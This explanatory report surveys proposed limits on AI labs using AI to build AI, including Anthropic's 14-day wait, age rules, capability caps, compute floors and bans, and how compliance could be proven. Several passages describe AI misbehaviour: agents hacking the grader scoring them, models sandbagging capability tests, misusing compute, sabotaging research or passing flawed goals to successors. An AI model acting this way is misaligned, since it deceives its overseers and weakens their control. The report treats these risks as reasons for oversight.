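# How frontier AI labs could comply internally with limits on using AI to develop AI

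## What is AI-assisted AI development, and why restrict it?

AI-assisted AI development is the use of AI systems to do or speed up the research and engineering that produce new AI models. The companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, now rely on it daily. Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) have both published figures on how much of their research their models carry out, and those figures rose steeply during 2026. Researchers and some of the companies' own executives have responded with proposals to limit the practice, ranging from a short wait before a new model may help build the next one to a complete ban on such help.

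AI-assisted AI development takes place almost entirely inside companies. For example, nobody outside the company sees an engineer ask a model to rewrite training code. Whether a limit works therefore depends on what happens inside the lab, which is hard to understand without some idea of how labs build models.

### How labs make a frontier model

The work starts with data. Staff gather text, computer code, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and junk. AI systems help sort this material. Labs also train new models partly on examples that older models wrote.

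In the next stage, pretraining, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) predicts what follows a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the next prediction. Repeating this across trillions of words takes many thousands of chips weeks or months. Before starting a run of that size, researchers test design changes on small models. AI agents (models that can run programs and pursue a task over many steps) can write the code for these tests, launch them and report the results.

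A freshly pretrained network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning does much to make it useful. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or another AI model. Models also help write the tasks.

Evaluation tests how capable and how dangerous the resulting model is. Labs use models here too, to write questions, play the attacker, and read records of test runs that are far too long for staff to read in full.

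All of this depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips and recovers when one fails. Making this software more efficient helps as much as adding chips, and the gain is easy to measure. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

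### Internal deployment and full recursive self-improvement

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it. Most of the activity described above is internal deployment, and some of it involves models that no customer has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026 and contributed to the company's recent speedup. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered any of them.

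People often call AI-assisted AI development "recursive self-improvement", but full recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds its more capable successor without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the phrase more broadly to mean AI's growing role in building the next generation, which he says has begun across the industry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote in November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future".

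So everything measured to date is assistance, in varying degrees. This assistance may still make a lab much faster, even if its people make every important decision.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic attributes the increase to two changes: in 2025 Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting code for engineers to paste, and in 2026 it began to work alone for longer stretches.

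Code volume is a poor proxy for research output. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI takes over all of it, they have twice as much time for everything else, which at best doubles their output.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate a researcher's gain from the eightfold figure. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and found a gain of more than twofold under each of the standard economic models he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and says that colleagues disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption about code quality, which Anthropic's caveat calls into question.

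Anthropic's broadest measure is its R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level supervision. The index rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September paper whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, cites this rise. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

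In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported in the same month that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

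Each of these numbers comes from the company it describes, and none measures how fast the models themselves are improving. An outside group examined that question in the autumn.

### How much faster the models improve

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though the labs let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

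The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used for training) does not explain the change. It guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

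Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes both reservations to METR itself. Part of the pattern also has a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress as early as April, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models were an advance in technique that need not have depended much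 on AI doing the research.

Employees' own estimates of their productivity add little. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the strongest internal model in October estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, points out that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for each technical employee doing four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

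The larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is some evidence for the finding, particularly because the finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

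Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it. It was less confident of this than before because, according to Benzinga (2026), its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic allowed that the true value might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.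 The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic and METR disagree less than the headlines implied, partly because they answer different questions. Anthropic's August statement compares research with and without AI, while METR's headline figure compares this year's pace with that of earlier years, whatever the cause of the change. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier level, still less than double. But researchers already had some help from AI in those earlier years, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

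METR still thought the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On the public evidence, it looks more likely than not that the acceleration is real and that AI is now its main cause. "About twice" is a fair central guess, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

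### The case for a limit

AI cannot easily shorten the time it takes to test a model. Evaluators have to probe the model, find out why it misbehaves, fix the fault and test again. If new models arrive twice as often, evaluators have half as long for each one. Amodei argues that this time is more valuable now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, he writes, but researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

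Human understanding may also decline as AI does more of the work. An engineer knows a design less well from reviewing it than from making it, and an engineer who supervises a hundred agents hardly knows their designs at all. The GovAI paper warns that people may end up with little or no oversight of automated research, and that this could happen quickly. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, but software can be copied, so automating their jobs could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The automated researchers would then build better successors and enlarge the workforce again. The paper calls the possible outcome an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

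Another worry is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could pass its faults on to its successor. This could happen if the model writes the successor's training examples, grades its answers and drafts the tests it must pass. The model need not intend this. A grader that overlooks a certain kind of cheating will reward that cheating thousands of times. Amodei also recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hack the grader that was scoring them, so interference with graders is not just a theoretical concern. A limit on using a new model for research gives people a chance to find such faults before they spread.

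### The case against

A sceptic can accept all of METR's measurements and still doubt that they justify a restriction. The lower end of METR's range is a speedup of 1.3 times, on the tasks where AI does best, and METR judged the risk from the July models to be low. Shortages of chips or data could also slow research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view changed several times as more information came in, and it does not claim confidence. However, a lab that insists on proof before it slows down may get that proof late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

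Delaying AI development can also harm people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and notes that his own father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. A broad limit could also slow protective work. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

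A lab that holds back alone may lose its lead to a less scrupulous competitor. Anthropic has said that a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider effect, and that it would slow or pause only if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Amodei himself considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

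These objections are stronger against a long unilateral halt than against a modest limit. The value of either depends largely on whether the lab uses the extra time well and whether anyone follows its example. Anthropic took a small first step in November 2026 by adopting a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones.

### From a rule to a compliance mechanism

A compliance mechanism is the means by which a rule changes what people and software in a lab do. If a chief executive announces such a rule, staff and their software agents will carry on as before unless something stops them. An engineer with slow training code has to know that asking a powerful new model to speed it up is off limits. An agent that runs overnight may not have been given the policy, so the system that connects it to the model has to refuse the request.

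Both cases assume we know what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question that Lorica thinks METR's findings have made more pressing. No frontier lab appears to have published a complete mechanism for complying internally with limits on using AI to develop AI. Material for one can be found in the labs' safety policies, outsiders' proposals, and the practice of older industries such as banking, where, as Amodei points out, regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

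## What forms could a restriction take?

The internal systems a lab needs depend on the rule it has to follow. For a two-week wait, it needs a reliable start date and a way to keep researchers from using one model, while for a rule about computing power, it needs records of what its chips were used for. Anthropic's 14-day wait appears to be the only standing rule of this kind that a frontier lab has adopted, so most of the forms below are proposals. The widest range is in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative suggestions for US regulation that the forecasting group put together in about a week.

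All of these rules limit how a lab develops models, whereas holding a finished model back from the public lets capabilities keep growing inside the lab, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

### A waiting period

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for frontier AI legislation, one of which is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is a waiting period of fixed length after training ends, during which the lab may not use the new model to make later models more capable.

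Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each model that advances the frontier, CNA reports. During that time, the company will not use the model for research intended to make future models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that staff may still use it for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. It could presumably also shorten or drop it, since Amodei describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI.

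The wait Amodei wants in law is much longer, starting at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would bind only frontier companies, and it too would exempt safety work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to demand more, so a lab might face different waits in different states and would be wise to make the number of days easy to change. The proposal has no bill text, sponsor or committee yet, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

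The two versions also cover different models. The legal wait would apply to a model with significantly greater capabilities than its predecessors, while Anthropic's applies to any model that advances the frontier. Under the legal version, a lab could therefore make a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. Anthropic's wording closes that gap, but if "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, a company in second place could train its strongest model yet without having to wait.

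A lab would also have to decide what counts as the end of training. Researchers can use a partly trained copy of a model at almost any point between pretraining and the last round of reinforcement learning. A rule about the first 14 days after training, read literally, does not cover that copy. A careful lab would start the restriction with the first usable version and lift it 14 days after the last round ends.

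### What a wait does to the pace

These waits limit how many generations of models a lab can build in a year. Suppose a lab has to wait *w* days before it may use its newest model for research, and then needs *b* days to build a successor. Each generation takes *w* + *b* days, so at most 365/(*w* + *b*) generations fit into a year.

| Wait | Generations a year if building takes 180 days | Generations a year if building takes 30 days |
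|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 75 days (the middle of Amodei's range) | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 270 days (about nine months, as AI Futures suggests) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The share of generations lost is *w*/(*w* + *b*), which rises as building gets faster. With Anthropic's wait, a lab with a six-month loop loses about 7% of its generations, and a lab with a one-month loop loses 32%. With a 75-day wait, the lab with the one-month loop would lose 71%. So a short wait barely slows a lab whose models take half a year to build, but slows it much more if AI cuts that time to weeks. Amodei makes the modest claim, reported by The Straits Times, that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

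A wait also caps the number of generations per year. If building took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is too many to be much of a restriction, and a 75-day wait would allow about five.

It is hard to say how long the loop takes at labs now, because labs develop several models at once, and the gap between two finished models can be much shorter than the time it took to build either. The three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 might suggest a loop of about a month, but the actual loop could be longer.

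The calculation overstates the effect of a wait because older models keep working in the meantime. If the previous model does research at a fraction *f* of the new one's speed, it does *fw* days' worth of the new model's work in *w* days, so the wait delays research by only (1 − *f*)*w* days. If the older model is 80% as fast, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays research by less than three days, and a lab with a one-month loop gets through 11.1 generations a year instead of 8.3. Staff can also spend the wait preparing experiments for the new model to run on day 15.

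When the wait is much longer than the building time, a lab may finish the successor with the older model before the wait is over. In the example above, the older model would need 37.5 days to do what the new model could do in 30. A lab under a nine-month wait could train several models in a row this way, using only older models to build them. How much it lost would depend on how far behind those older models were, and a nine-month-old model is further behind when AI improves faster.

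### An age rule

AI Futures' best guess at a lasting rule on research tools would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. This is in effect a very long waiting period, but it covers every model the lab uses for research, including minor updates and models from other companies.

A lab would have to keep a register of when each of its models finished training, and cut off research access to any model less than nine months old. A year-old model may have gone through a round of reinforcement learning last week, so its age would have to be counted from its latest training of any kind. AI Futures would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

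Under the rule, the public would probably get to use a model before the lab's own capability researchers did, which would reverse the usual order. Amodei has written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. If its training ended in February, a nine-month rule would have kept it out of Anthropic's research until November, five months after the hold ended. AI Futures thinks this order would help society respond to new models.

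It gives two other reasons to favor the rule. Older models are less able to sabotage research or to shape the next model's goals to match their own, so the rule delays when a lab's research tools could do either. The rule also has little effect unless AI progress becomes very fast, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect it to burden them little.

### A capability cap

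A model's age is only a rough guide to its capability. A capability cap would instead bar labs from using a model for AI research if it scores above a set level on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The regulator could raise the level over time. AI Futures considers this more complicated than an age rule, and thinks a permanently fixed cap would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

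The lab would have to test every new model before letting researchers use it, and it would have a reason to want a low score. It might train a model to underperform on tests of AI research, which is known as sandbagging. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the lab's records for signs that it trained the model to fail. Tests can also become too easy, as some of Anthropic's already have, and a cap is useless once most new models get top marks.

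Under Amodei's other proposal on capability, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This would apply whatever tools a lab used to make the models. He prefers this to limits on computing power, but does not give values for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. The industry also has no agreed measure of capability. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a step towards one.

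### Compute floors

AI Futures proposes that frontier companies devote at least 70% of their compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do the work. Researchers could use any model they liked but would have very little compute to run it.

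Customer work can still feed back into development. A lab might pay an outside company to generate training data for it with the lab's own model, or train on records of customers' sessions. AI Futures proposes that companies agree not to do either.

The safety floor raises a harder problem, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. AI Futures would require labs to publish the research done under the floor, so that auditors need not decide whether it is safety or capability research. A company that used the floor for capability research would pay for the compute and then share the results with every competitor. But a lab might keep its production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. AI Futures suggests starting with a floor of about 5%. Labs would publish all results by default, along with all code except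 for agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Safety researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. If this produced safety progress without much capability progress, the floor could rise to 25%.

Raising the customer floor to 100% would pause frontier training, because all compute would have to serve customers or sit idle. AI Futures sees this as a stopgap that a government could impose almost immediately. A lab could still partly get around the pause by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

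### Permission on conditions

Other proposals would let AI-assisted work continue as long as the lab had certain protections. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes four recommendations, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

Two of them apply by the time AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which giving up AI agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, people at the lab should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. They shouldn't rely on AI systems to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.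 The lab should also have tools that detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run, and a plan for restricting the agents or shutting them down.

The other two concern a possibly later stage, at which agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. "Catastrophic" here means able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Before that stage, a lab should be ready to tell its government quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that its AI-accelerated research creates, including risks from models it uses only internally. It should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software.

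The first threshold may be close. If AI doubles a lab's output, giving up AI would reduce output roughly as much as losing half the staff. Kwa's rough estimate of a more than twofold gain would therefore put Anthropic at or past the threshold, if his assumption about code quality holds. Nothing automatically follows from crossing it, because Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". To turn the recommendations into a restriction, a lab or government would have to add a rule that AI-assisted capability research stops at the threshold until the protections are in place.

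Davidson (2025) proposed that a lab pause once AI has doubled its pace of software progress, unless the lab already has strong security, monitoring and outside oversight. Software progress means improvement from better algorithms, data and techniques rather than more chips. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note published by the research organisation Forethought, he considers a tripling very dangerous and sets the threshold at a doubling to leave a margin.

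To measure the doubling, Davidson would have the lab check every two months whether it has made three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in 18 months or less. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model halved every year at the earlier pace, three years of progress would cut it to an eighth. The threshold would be met if the lab made that cut within 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. In case progress speeds up too abruptly for this check, the lab would also test whether each new model can carry out research tasks on its own. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is not directly comparable, because METR measured scores on capability tests against a baseline of 2024 and 2025.

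The same note contains an early version of the "speed limit". The lab would work out how fast it could advance while staying safe under its current procedures, and commit to going no faster. Amodei's wait is much easier to apply because it requires only a date, but it does not guarantee any particular speed. Davidson would let a lab exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He also suggests that labs use more than twice as much internal compute to run AI on alignment work as on capability work, though he is less sure of this than of his other measures.

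AI Futures would go further and limit the risk of catastrophe directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. Its example is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If the risks are independent, 18 months at that rate add up to about a 42% chance of catastrophe. That is close to the total of around 40% that AI Futures thinks is the best the US might manage alone while staying ahead of China. AI Futures admits that this is enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion per flight hour.

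### A total ban

Proposed bans differ in whether they target a kind of AI system or the process of developing it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under such a law, a lab might still use AI in its research as long as the resulting system was not superintelligent. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a ban on self-improving AI, which would target the development process, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. How much of a lab's current work that would stop depends on whether "self-improving" includes a model that helps human engineers.

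The strictest rule on how labs do AI research would forbid any use of AI in it. AI Futures mentions this option but does not recommend it for domestic policy. Complying would take much more than removing coding assistants, because labs also rely on models for training data and grading.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would stop frontier development altogether (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four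 times as much compute.

Better algorithms would let labs get more out of each permitted operation, so the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. A lab could continue serving its existing models, but it would have to house any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility and initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

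### Why AI Futures prefers some forms to others

AI Futures orders its options mainly by how hard they are to carry out. It would begin with the pause, which requires little preparation by a government, and then move to either the compute floors or the age rule. The risk limit comes last because it needs more skilled assessors than now exist, but AI Futures considers it the best system if governments can make it work.

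The group used its own forecasting model to project the effects of the floors and the nine-month age rule. It assumed the floors begin at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It also assumed the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. In these projections, the floors add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. Compared with the floors, the age rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

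AI Futures thinks time is worth more at the later stage, when haste is more dangerous and the available AI systems are more useful for safety research. By that reasoning, its projections favour the age rule over the floors, though AI Futures does not draw this conclusion and has studied the age rule in less depth. It considers both worse than a well-run risk limit. If a lab catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, slowing down helps, but the more important step is to withdraw the model. A risk limit would reward the lab for doing so, or for choosing a safer but more expensive design, while the floors and the age rule treat careful and careless labs alike.

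These projections rest on the group's model and its forecasters' assumptions, and no lab has worked under any of the rules they describe. The argument about timing is more persuasive than any exact curve. AI Futures' staff disagree about whether strict limits should begin now or closer to Automated Coder, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They agree on trying moderate versions immediately, especially a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

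### Which rules a lab could show it had obeyed

A lab that obeys a rule may still be unable to prove it. The kind of proof differs a good deal with the form of restriction.

| Form | What the lab would have to show | Where a dispute is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When training ended, and that nobody used the model for capability research before the wait was over | The purpose of each use |
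| Age rule | The age of every model used in AI research | Retrained models, and what counts as AI research |
| Capability cap | A test score for every model used in AI research | Whether the score is too low |
| Compute floors | How much compute went to each activity | Whether the labels are honest |
| Permission on conditions | That the protections exist and work | Almost every judgement |
| Total ban | No large training runs and no forbidden research | Hidden chips and small-scale research |

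Compute floors are probably the easiest of the lasting rules to check, because chips can be counted and a lab already has to schedule their use. Auditors would need to confirm that customer traffic comes from customers. Publishing research would reduce the need to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures prefers auditors with extensive access to the company, but thinks heavy penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough.

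To show that it kept to a waiting period, a lab has to prove that its staff did not intend to advance capabilities when they used the new model. An engineer who asks the model to find a bug in training code may be doing safety work or capability work, and a record of chip use would be the same in both cases. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or any log of the jobs that involved the new model. The wait may also end before an auditor arrives, so the lab would have to collect evidence during it.

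Compliance would be much easier to prove if the wait had no exemptions. Staff and software agents reach a model through the model gateway, an internal service that can grant, refuse and log access. Fourteen days without a request would prove that the lab had waited, as long as there was no other route to the model. But the safety teams could not use the model during that time either, and much of the reason for waiting is to give them time with it.

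An age rule is somewhat easier to audit than a short wait because it always applies, so an inspector can visit on any day and ask which models the researchers are using. Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research, which AI Futures believes they could learn to do with practice. Under a capability cap, they would also have to run or repeat the capability tests.

Large training runs are hard to hide from someone who can inspect the chips, so the part of a total ban that covers them is comparatively easy to verify. The ban on research is harder to verify because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

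Conditions leave the most room for argument. An assessor could ask engineers to explain a training run without help from AI, but people could disagree about whether the explanation shows thorough understanding. AI Futures worries that companies will press assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. In either case, bias would be very difficult to prove.

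## Which work is restricted and which is exempt?

To obey a waiting period, an engineer has to know which models it covers, when it starts, what counts as using a model, and what counts as capability research, meaning work intended to make future models more capable. Public debate has mostly skipped these definitions. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI would mean or how it would work, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if better ones aren't ready.

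Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait is the closest thing to a working text. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the key sentence but considers the promise hopelessly weak. The wait applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Under the longer wait that Amodei wants in law, a lab could not use a much more capable model to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The two phrases restrict different work, despite their similar wording.

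### Which models, and from when

Testing whether a new model advances the frontier takes time, and researchers may want to use the model before the results are in. The safe default is to treat every new model as covered until tests show otherwise.

The lab also has to choose the tests. An overall capability score is simple, but a model with a mediocre overall score can still be the lab's best at writing training code, the ability that matters most here. It would be safer to cover any model that beats the lab's existing ones on either the overall score or a set of AI research tasks. The rule would still miss an old model that becomes much more useful through better software tools, because no training has taken place.

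The clock's start date matters just as much. Suppose pretraining ends on day 0 and the last round of reinforcement learning ends on day 60.

- If the clock starts at the end of pretraining, the wait is over on day 14. The model is still a poor assistant at that point, so the lab has given up almost nothing.
- If the clock starts at the end of later training, the wait runs from day 60 to day 74. Until day 60, researchers are free to use the unfinished model.
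- If each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) has its own clock, researchers on day 60 can use the copy from day 46. Capability research carries on throughout, two weeks behind the newest copy.

The cautious reading, which starts the restriction at the first usable copy, would keep the model out of capability research until day 74. If a lab updates its model every week, however, each update would restart the restriction, and researchers could never use the model for that work. The lab therefore has to say which updates restart it. A reasonable choice is any update that is meant to raise capability or that raises the test scores by more than a stated margin.

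The phrase "future AI models" could also cover later versions of a model that is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so if the restrictions applied as soon as a version was usable, the lab could not finish training the model. The rule should allow a model to learn from its own attempts but still restrict its use to write tasks or grade answers for a different model.

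### What counts as use

Typing a request to the new model counts as use. So does leaving an agent running on it overnight, or switching an automatic code reviewer to it, even though nobody types a request after the switch. The rule also has to cover the model's answers, because a colleague on an exempt team might pass one on to someone on a restricted team.

Research in which the new model is the subject is harder to classify. Suppose a lab tests its new model on a set of mathematics problems. The pretraining team can use the scores to judge whether its latest mix of data worked, which helps with the next model, but the new model hasn't done any research. Banning such tests would be self-defeating, because the safety team needs the same results to learn what the model can do. A lab could allow the tests and let everyone see the scores, but not let the new model analyse them for the people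 planning its successor.

### The exemption for safety and security

The safety exemptions in Anthropic's wait and in Amodei's proposed law give researchers time to study the new model, but a broad exemption can cancel much of the delay. Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add up to 84 days of delay, assuming for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. Exempt work that also improves the next model would reduce that delay. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between capability work and exempt "safety-targeted work", though it adds that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge where the line falls.

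Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, but engineers need to know which tasks those fields include. Anthropic's use of the six-week delay to its next model shows how broad the fields can be. Mathur reports that the company is improving its reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks) and pretraining data to make its models better aligned. Claude is also helping to write in-house replacements for outside software, to make the company's systems more secure. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and more than 100 others are following.

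All of this could be sincere safety work and still make the next model more capable. If an environment is harder to cheat in, the model has to learn to do the task properly. A replacement for an outside software library may be both safer and faster. The people who moved know a lot about making models stronger, and they will notice useful things on any team. Labs might also relabel capability work on purpose, but safety and capability work would be hard to separate even if nobody did.

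### Publication instead of classification

AI Futures Project wants labs to publish the work done under its safety floor because so much research is both safety and capability work, and because a lab knows far more than a regulator about what an experiment is for and where it could lead. Good auditors inside the lab could narrow that gap in knowledge, but even a perfectly informed auditor would still face research that is both.

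A lab could attach the same condition to the safety exemption in a waiting period, so that staff may use the new model for safety work during the wait if the lab publishes the results and most of the code. As with the floor, a lab that abused the exemption would help its competitors, and outsiders could spot the most blatant abuses by reading what the lab published.

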